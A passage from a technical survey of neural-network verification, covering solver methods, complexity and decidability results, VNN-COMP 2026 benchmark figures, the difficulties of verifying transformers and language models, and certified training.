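Reluplex-style verifiers search directly for a counterexample. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for solving linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to disagree. Suppose it looks for an input with y = 2.6. It might begin with both ReLU inputs at 0 and their outputs at 2 and 0.6. The outputs add up to 2.6, but a ReLU with input 0 must output 0. Raising z₁ to 2 repairs the first neuron but forces x₁ = x₂ = 1, so z₂ is 0, which does not match the second neuron's output of 0.6. Raising z₂ to 0.6 repairs the second neuron but forces x₂ down to 0.4, which lowers z₁ to 1.4 and makes the first neuron wrong again. When repairs keep undoing each other like this, the solver splits on a neuron, and simplex then shows that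 none of the resulting cases has a solution.

The search is easier when a counterexample exists. To violate the property y ≤ 1.5, the solver can try outputs of 1 and 0.6 by setting z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.6. These values require x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, a point in the square, so the solver has found a counterexample without splitting.

Set-based verifiers, such as NNV, nnenum and CORA, compute the set of all values the network can produce and then check it against the property. The square of inputs becomes a diamond of pairs (z₁, z₂) with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Interval arithmetic encloses the diamond in a square, whose corner (2, 2) gave the bound of 4. An exact method cuts the diamond along the two axes into four triangles and applies the ReLUs to each. The triangle where both values are positive stays the same, two others flatten into line segments, and the last shrinks to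 the point (0, 0). Together they form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), on which y ranges from 0 to 2.

We can use this one set to prove the property with 2.5, refute the one with 1.5, and answer any other question about the output. An SMT-style solver must start a new search for each question, but it can stop at the first counterexample and never has to describe the whole set. Exact sets also break into more pieces at every layer, so many set-based tools give up completeness and enclose the pieces in a single simpler shape.

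### The number of cases

A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these combinations never occur. In a network with two inputs and one layer of ten neurons, for example, each neuron switches between on and off along a line in the plane. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations can occur.

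According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden layers with at most n neurons each, has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. In ACAS Xu, a similar count shows that each of the six hidden layers can cut each existing region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, which gives at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. No computer could visit that many one by one, but branch and bound can still succeed because a good bound settles many combinations of signs at once, as it did for both signs of z₂ in the case z₁ ≤ 0.

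### Impossibility theorems and finite networks

This procedure may be slow, but it always ends with the right answer. Some authors still argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle, usually on the basis of theorems from computability theory. Those arguments are sound only if the theorems' premises hold for a single fixed, finite network.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is the best known. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no single algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its function has that property. The theorem applies only to collections of programs rich enough to express every computation, including computations that never end. Feedforward networks don't form such a collection, because each network evaluates every neuron once and stops, and the case analysis above decides every linear property for all of them. The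 theorem also doesn't limit what can be decided about a single program, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, although people may not know which.

Verification can become undecidable when a network runs in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer can simulate any computer program if their output feeds back into their input without limit. Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also includes an undecidability proof for recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length. If the loop is limited to a fixed number of rounds T, the problem is decidable again, because a verifier can unroll the loop into one feedforward network T times as deep.

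A newer argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a string of random digits has higher complexity than a string of a million zeros. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes a single interaction as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy that the output should satisfy. P(x) means that the output complies. Hasan proves that any sound formal system has a limit on n above which it cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If such proofs existed for large n, a program shorter than n could search through all proofs, find one, and print its x, which would make K(x) > n false.

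The theorem is correct, but its proof uses only the second half of the statement, K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that formal systems cannot prove K(x) > n for large n. Adding P(x) to this unprovable statement does not make P(x) unprovable on its own. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity, but the small network is a counterexample. If x₁ and x₂ each have a million random digits, the interaction is extremely complex, but two additions and a comparison are enough to prove that y is at most 2.5. The three-case proof covers all such inputs at once.

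Hasan's premise that compliant interactions can have unlimited complexity also fails for a network on a real machine. With 32-bit numbers, an ACAS Xu network's five inputs take up 160 bits and its 13,305 parameters take up 425,760 bits. A program that contains the network and the policy can compute the output from the input, so the complexity K(x) of an interaction is at most the sum of these two sizes plus the length of the policy and some fixed code.

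Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a general verifier. That may be good engineering, but the theorem doesn't support it, because if a formal system could not prove P(x), nobody could attach a proof of P(x) in that system.

### NP-completeness

Decidable problems can still take too long to solve. Deciding whether a linear property of a ReLU network with rational weights has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, since a fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Deciding whether the property holds is co-NP-complete, which means that its "no" answers are the ones with short proofs.

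Wurm (2026) recalls in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* why the problem is in NP. A proposed proof lists which neurons are on and which part of the property fails, and linear programming then checks quickly whether an input with that pattern exists.

Wurm shows that the problem is as hard as any in NP by turning 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Pairs of ReLUs compute the truth of each variable and of its negation, and another pair per clause adds three of these values and caps the sum at 1. The output is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so inputs strictly between 0 and 1 can't reach the full number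 of clauses unless some choice of true and false does too.

For m clauses, the property "the output is at most m − 0.5" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses that use all three, and every choice of true and false violates exactly one of them. The network for all eight clauses has 29 neurons and never outputs more than 7. If one clause is removed, the network can still output 7, which now means that every remaining clause is satisfied. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would solve 3-SAT quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP.

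Restricting the shape of a network does not necessarily make verification easier. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks*, verification remains NP-complete for networks four neurons wide if their depth is unlimited. If both the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, and enumerating them takes polynomial time, although the exponent can be enormous. Checking whether a network is monotonic, or whether two networks are equivalent, is co-NP-complete, like the standard problem. Wurm shows that some security questions are harder, such as whether a network contains a backdoor, a pattern that triggers bad behaviour on every input to which an attacker adds it. If the pattern comes from a finite alphabet, this problem lies one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

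NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks may well be easier to verify than networks built from logic puzzles. However, Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, even if every weight is changed by a small random amount.

These results also leave open whether fast algorithms exist, which depends on whether P, the class of problems computers can solve in polynomial time, equals NP. AI settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but not this one. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

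### The refuted hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, NP-complete problems might take far less than exponential time. For more precise lower bounds, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed a day later with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results come with proofs in Lean. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

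2^O(n log log n / √log n)

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make ETH false.

In network verification, the result most affected is Froese and colleagues' proof that, under ETH, no algorithm can do essentially better than enumerating the regions of a network. Enumeration may still be optimal, but the proof no longer supports that conclusion. Their proofs of NP-hardness do not use ETH. Their evidence that the number of inputs must appear in the exponent does not use it either, and rests on a separate assumption that nobody has refuted.

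Weaker hypotheses can restore many of the lost lower bounds. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^c) for any c below 1. They prove that this bound carries over to any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated with at most a constant-factor increase in size. Wurm's translation qualifies because it turns n variables and m clauses into 4n + 2m + 1 neurons. Under the hypothesis, then, no complete verifier can handle every network of N neurons in time 2^(N^c) for any c below 1. The result on enumeration needs a different assumption, about finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph of k rows with k points each. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds*, explains that this assumption restores the old lower bound for the clique problem.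 Froese and colleagues' argument starts from that bound.

No faster verifier had followed from the refutation by early December 2026. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is about 0.97, so the running-time formula would save only 3% of the exponent even if its hidden constant were 1, and that constant is huge. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version and found that, on formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would overtake the best known methods at about 2^420 clauses, which is more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

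The saving for 3-SAT also tends not to carry over to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of graph problems whose natural encodings need about n log n variables, which is already too many to preserve the saving. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) proves some saving for every problem in NP, but measures it against t, the number of steps needed to check a proposed solution. For an ACAS Xu network, reading the parameters alone takes 13,305 steps. A running time slightly below 2^13,305 doesn't help, because trying every on/off combination requires solving only 2^300 linear programs.

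Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new clause from every dead end to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat this method.

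## How large a network can be verified

The complexity results give little guidance about a particular trained network. The best evidence for individual networks comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total. Each instance is one network with one property and one time limit.

### The rules

The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A team can choose, for example, a machine with a 24 GB GPU, or one with more CPUs and no GPU. Time limits are short, such as 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers in safeNLP and 100 seconds for several sets of image classifiers.

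As Ladner and colleagues explain, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, which cancels 15 correct answers. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but the organisers counted another 86 of its answers as wrong, so it scored zero on that benchmark. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers treat a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

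### Results in 2026

The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances of the smaller extended track. Across both tracks, it solved every instance in 19 of the 30 benchmarks, including safeNLP and all three that use ACAS Xu. The table shows the other 11 and the share that a deliberately simple baseline tool solved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the year before.

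| Benchmark | Baseline, 2026 | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 0% | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Challenging certified training | 18.3% | – | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 16.5% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0% | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| CORA image classifiers | 81.7% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 17.5% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
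| YOLO object detector | 11.1% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| cGAN image generators | 0% | 100% | 95.2% |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 18.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Power-grid optimisation | 24.6% | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| MetaRoom (small camera movements) | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

α,β-CROWN left 209 instances of the main track unsolved. Vision transformers account for 77 of them, and another 113 come from the CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and certified-training benchmarks, which all test the robustness of image classifiers.

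The overall figure of 94% is high largely because almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, which uses networks with about 4,000 parameters. An instance also counts as "solved" when a tool finds a counterexample. For the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, in about a second each. The benchmark isn't enough to confirm this result, which would be a remarkable advance. Its designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably also get a perfect score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

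Progress since 2025 has been uneven. The clearest gain was on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances, up from 129. It showed no improvement on vision transformers, where it solved 123 instances, down from 125, though a difference of two means little because many benchmarks draw their instances at random. Another tool, NNV, appeared to solve 95% of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2025, but 19 of its 190 proofs counted as wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples. In 2026 it solved 52.5%.

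The baseline, SuperSimple, first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient. If that fails, it computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, without splitting the problem into subproblems. It ran without a graphics processor and solved 1,551 instances (46%), but gave 14 wrong answers, all on logic puzzles encoded as networks. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982), because a proof needs bounds that are tight enough over the whole input set, while one violating input is enough for a counterexample.

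### Why parameter count misleads

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about 2,000 times fewer, yet more than a third of their instances remain unsolved. Another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone's controller, uses a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances, but no other tool proved any of the 68 properties that hold.

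The comparison between VGG16 and the transformers is not entirely fair. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a basic verifier could already handle, while some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. These differences are a reason not to judge difficulty by the number of parameters. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons are unstable, how large the input set is, and how tight the relaxation is.

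A benchmark called Relusplitter isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its designers take a network and a property from an earlier competition and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The property is exactly as true as before, but harder to prove. To see how this can happen, take a stable neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is simply z. Now replace the neuron with

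2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

This expression also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2 the true value is 2, but the relaxation allows anything from 1.5 to 2.5. SuperSimple solved 43% of the Relusplitter instances, while α,β-CROWN, which can split, solved all of them.

The number of unstable neurons depends on the input set. An example is the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), on the box of inputs within ε of (0.8, 0.2). At the centre, the two ReLU inputs are 1 and 0.6, and each can vary by up to 2ε. If ε is at most 0.3, both neurons are stable and the network computes 2x₁ throughout the box. Above 0.3 the second neuron becomes unstable, and above 0.5 the first does too.

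Verifiers can handle quite large networks if the property being checked is narrow enough. α,β-CROWN solved 99% of the instances in MetaRoom, whose networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera in those instances moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. On VGG16, α,β-CROWN needed between 9 and 26 seconds for 15 of the properties and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. Having few inputs also helps. Several tools completely solved a benchmark that includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, because they can divide a two-dimensional input region into small pieces.

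Networks of the same kind tend to get harder to verify as they grow. For the certified-training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On one dataset, 6.6% of the runs timed out for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. With a perturbation four times as large, only about 1.3% timed out for either width. Those networks had been trained for the larger perturbation, so training can outweigh the effect of perturbation size.

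### The relaxation barrier

The relaxation from the previous section encloses each ReLU's graph in a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A verifier that treats neurons one at a time and uses convex sets therefore can't get a tighter relaxation. For the small network on the full square of inputs, the best bound from these triangles is 3, although the true maximum is 2.

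In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that many of the fast verifiers of the time approximately solved the same linear program, built from such triangles. To test whether the approximations caused the loose bounds, they spent more than 22 years of processor time solving the program exactly for networks that classify small images. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could refute, so the looseness came from the triangles themselves. The researchers called this a convex relaxation barrier.

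SuperSimple uses single-neuron bounds and no splitting, so its results give a rough idea of what this approach can prove today. It produced 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which suggests that the approach cannot prove most of the competition's true properties, though some of the difference is due to hardware.

Constraints on several neurons at once, such as the cutting planes in the previous section, can get past the single-neuron limit. But convexity has a cost even when the constraints on a layer are perfect. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). One of the two is always 0, so the possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form an L shape along the axes. The smallest convex set around the L is a triangle that also contains (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the next layer computes

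y = h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

which is the smaller of h₁ and h₂. The true value of y is always 0, but at (0.5, 0.5) it would be 0.5. No convex constraint on the first layer can exclude that point without also excluding pairs that really occur.

A constraint that spans both layers would solve this example. But Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev later proved that, for any fixed number of neurons and layers that the constraints cover jointly, some networks still get loose bounds. They also proved that multi-neuron constraints can become exact if the verifier first divides the input set into suitable convex pieces or adds certain extra neurons to the network. In the example, splitting at x = 0 is enough, because h₂ is 0 on one side and h₁ is 0 on the other. Cutting planes therefore reduce the number of splits but do not eliminate the need for splitting.

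### Memory

Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. For each neuron it bounds, a verifier that works backwards through a network stores a coefficient for each neuron in an earlier layer. For two layers of 100,000 neurons each, that is 10 billion coefficients, or 40 gigabytes at 32 bits each, which exceeds the 24 gigabytes of the competition's graphics processors. Verifiers save memory by skipping stable neurons and exploiting the regular structure of image networks, but they still run out on larger networks.

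*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard implementations require the weights and the coefficients to fit on a single processor. The paper adapts two techniques from the training of large models to α,β-CROWN's bounding library, so that several processors can share the load. A verifier can then compute bounds for larger networks, but the bounds are no tighter than before.

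Another approach is to split the network in two. The verifier chooses a set M, proves that the first half maps every permitted input into M, and then proves that the second half gives an acceptable output for everything in M. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, which is common in conventional software, to neural networks. The result depends on the choice of M. If the small network is split after its ReLUs, the bound on y is 4 when M is the square given by interval arithmetic, and 2 when M is the exact triangle of outputs.

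### What a transformer adds

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and small patches in an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its characteristic operation, attention, computes three further lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The score between two tokens is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries in one token's query and the other's key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

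In a ReLU network, the verifier only ever multiplies a varying quantity by a fixed weight. In attention, both factors of a product vary with the input. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest pair of linear lower bounds on their product is

qk ≥ q + k − 1 and qk ≥ −q − k − 1

At q = k = 0, both bounds allow a product of −1, although the actual product is 0. Queries and keys come from the same input, so treating them as independent adds to the error. For example, if q and k both equal x, their product is x², which is never negative, but the bounds still allow −1 at x = 0.

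Splitting also helps here. If x lies between 0 and 1, the bounds for that range show that the product is not negative, and the same is true between −1 and 0. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduces GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits functions other than the ReLU. The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero, but products and smooth curves have no obvious splitting point, so GenBaB computes good ones in advance and stores them in a table. The number of cases remains a problem. If a score adds up 64 products, splitting each of the 128 factors once gives up to 2¹²⁸ cases.

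A verifier can also look for better linear bounds. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so the verifier can adjust the weights, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes for ReLUs. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this idea in one of the two methods in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. They verified many instances that earlier methods could not, and the advantage of their bounds over earlier ones was larger in deeper networks.

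Softmax creates a different problem. With two tokens whose scores s₁ and s₂ lie between −1 and 1, the first token's weight is

1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

which ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. The same holds for the second token. If the verifier bounds the two weights separately, both can be 0.88 at once, and they add up to 1.76. Suppose both tokens have the value 1. Their weighted average is then exactly 1, but the verifier's upper bound is 1.76. It can avoid this particular error by keeping track of the fact that the weights add up to 1, at the cost of a more complicated relaxation.

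Most transformers also normalise each token's list of numbers, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The divisor varies with the input and can come close to zero. For a list of two numbers, normalisation returns (1, −1) if the first is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is, so when the numbers are nearly equal, a tiny uncertainty about them becomes the largest possible uncertainty about the result. The problem is less severe for longer lists, and real implementations add a small constant to the divisor, but the bounds can still become very loose. The vision transformer benchmark avoids the problem by using batch normalisation instead, which divides by constants once training is over.

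The networks are also simpler in other ways. Each has two or three layers, whereas large language models have dozens. They divide an image into 4 or 16 patches and treat each patch as a token. Every token can attend to every other, so 16 patches give 256 scores per attention unit, while a text of 1,000 tokens gives up to a million. The property only requires the classification to stay the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

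### Generated text

Everything so far concerns networks that run once and return a few scores. A language model that writes text runs once for every token and adds each new token to its input. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens can take

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

different forms. A large number of possibilities does not by itself rule out a proof, since even a small box of images contains an astronomical number of them. For images, however, a few linear inequalities can describe the outputs for the whole box. Texts have no such convenient shape. Changing one token to "not" can reverse the meaning of everything that follows.

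Choosing a token is also a jump. If a verifier bounds the next-token scores for a whole set of prompts, and the bounds for "yes" and "no" overlap, it must follow both continuations. If two candidates remain at every step, there are 2^1,000 (about 10^301) possible texts after 1,000 steps. Looser bounds leave more candidates. If the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, even a single prompt has many possible continuations.

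A program can examine every text in the tree if the tree is limited. Keeping only the three most likely tokens at each of ten steps, for example, leaves 59,049 texts. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to such a tree, using a logic that can express statements like "the probability of reaching an offensive word is below 1%". The result holds only for one starting text and the part of the tree that the program keeps. Even with three tokens per step, a thousand steps would give about 10^477 texts.

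### Worst-case results on language models

Proofs about language have therefore concentrated on classifiers. In safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances within the 20-second limit for each, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. But the verified network has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons and takes 30 numbers as input. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, the much larger language model that computes the sentence's embedding.

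In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) aim to verify the language model as well. They developed a framework for proving that a model's prediction stays the same when words are replaced with synonyms, and they apply it to gender bias and toxic text detection. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions of the sentence. A verifier can cover them all together by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a small region. The guarantee applies only to the classification of a given sentence and only to the listed synonyms.

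Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are far larger than the networks in these proofs. The open model that the AuxSpec team trained to write Lean specifications has 27 billion parameters, about 350,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, but these models are also harder to verify by better measures, since they have more layers, longer inputs and many more products of varying quantities. None of the competition's benchmarks covers free text written by a language model. For models of this size, researchers mostly rely on sampling, which can bound how often failures occur but can't rule them out.

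Proofs can still cover small parts of a transformer. Researchers in interpretability look for circuits, groups of components that carry out one recognisable task, such as closing a bracket. They usually support their explanations with examples and experiments. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, turns such explanations into claims that a solver can check. He fixes a finite set of inputs and a short list of candidate tokens, then extracts the circuit. The checks include, for example, whether the circuit is equivalent to a simpler description on all those inputs and whether each connection is necessary. A successful check covers every input in the set, but not the behaviour of the full model on other text.

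## Making a network easier to prove things about

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by designing or training it so that easily computed bounds on its outputs are tight. If they can't change the network, they can study how it works and use that knowledge to shorten the proof.

### Certified training

Ordinary training repeatedly runs the network on a labelled example, computes a loss that is larger the worse the network's scores are, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower that loss. Certified training replaces the loss at the example with an upper bound on the loss over a box of inputs around that example.

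Most methods compute this bound with interval arithmetic, which researchers in this field call interval bound propagation. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain, the program describes each box by its centre c and its half-width r in every direction. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

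where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU then acts on the two ends, c′ − r′ and c′ + r′, separately. After the last layer, the program takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and computes the loss from those.

In the two-class example from the section on specifications, class A scores 2x₁ − x₂ and class B scores x₁ + x₂, so at (0.8, 0.2) they score 1.4 and 1.0. With ε = 0.1, the half-widths of their score intervals are 0.3 and 0.2, so A could score as little as 1.1 and B as much as 1.2. This puts the lower bound on A's lead at −0.1, although the true lead never falls below 0.1. The usual two-class loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is 0.51 for the actual lead of 0.4 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.74 for the bound of −0.1.

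Training now lowers the 0.74 by shrinking weights that widen the intervals more than they help. Suppose it removes x₂ from both scores, leaving 2x₁ for A and x₁ for B. The worst-case lead rises to 0.5, and the example passes. But the old classifier chose A when x₁ was more than twice x₂, and the new one ignores x₂. If x₂ carries information about the class, accuracy falls.

Training on the full box from the start tends to be unstable, so researchers begin with ordinary training and enlarge ε gradually. The strongest recent methods also mix in a second loss, computed at the worst input an attack can find inside the box. The true worst-case loss lies between this attack loss and the interval bound, because the attack may miss the worst input and the bound overestimates the loss. The mixture is no longer an upper bound, but the final result is still sound because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN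 checks the finished network separately. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) notes that certified training can also reduce the number of unstable neurons, which helps verifiers that use branch and bound.

### Why loose bounds often train better

Tighter relaxations usually don't train better networks than interval arithmetic does, even though interval arithmetic gave the worst bounds in the section on small networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network for handwritten digits with several relaxations. They could certify 86.8% of images after training with intervals, but only 70.2% after training with CROWN, the linear relaxation that α,β-CROWN builds on.

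They also proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter one certify at least as many examples. Good weights therefore exist, and gradient descent fails to find them. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, show how this can happen with a single neuron,

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

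where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight to train. CROWN chooses the lower line for the ReLU by a fixed rule, with slope 1 if the positive part of the input range is longer than the negative part and slope 0 otherwise. For w above 0 the resulting lower bound on y is w, and for w at or below 0 it is 1. At w = 0.1 the bound is thus 0.1, and its gradient favours a larger w. Nothing in the gradient indicates that the bound jumps to 1 a short step in the other direction. For this neuron, interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum, which is 1 up to w = 1 and w beyond that, without a jump.

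Balauca and colleagues smoothed out such jumps by averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, this raised the certified accuracy of training with the CROWN relaxation from 90.0% to 91.9%, while the best result with intervals was 91.2%. The loss surface therefore explains much of the paradox, though smoothing it produced only a small gain. Interval training also has the advantage of pushing the network towards weights for which interval bounds are tight.

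### The cost in accuracy

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. An ordinary network of moderate size classifies about 95% of the test images correctly. The table shows the accuracy that remains after training for robustness to changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 in each colour value. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved robustness. The figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), and the certified-training benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe.

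| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 88.7% | about 0% | 73.6% | about 0% |
| Intervals, carefully tuned | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Competition network | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Competition network, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 34.6% |

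The first row shows that a network can be robust without being provably so. At 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 72.4% of the images, yet α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. AD-CERT starts from this network and trains a second one to imitate its output probabilities on attacked images, using interval bounds to compute the certified part of the loss. The second network's standard accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the first's at 2/255 and 19.9 points lower at 8/255.

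Better verifiers would recover little of that loss. For AD-CERT at 8/255, attacks failed on 36.7% of the images and the verifier proved 35.8% robust, so a better verifier could add at most 0.9 points. The rest of the shortfall comes from the network itself. A better verifier might prove more for the wider competition network at 2/255, which had the many timeouts mentioned in the previous section.

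The last two columns also show how little has changed for larger perturbations. Plain interval training dates from 2018, but once Kaulen and colleagues tuned it properly, it came within half a point of the newest methods at 8/255. They conclude that progress has stalled. They also followed the common practice of tuning settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse almost everywhere, so published figures probably overstate how well these networks would do on new photographs.

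Language has been harder still. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports an attempt to train Mamba, a sequence model that reads text with a running memory instead of attention, to withstand synonym substitutions. The researchers decided in advance to aim for 60% of documents certified and 78% standard accuracy, but they reached 47.6% and 61.7%.

### Networks whose output can only change slowly

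Another way to make proofs cheap is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. A network F is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

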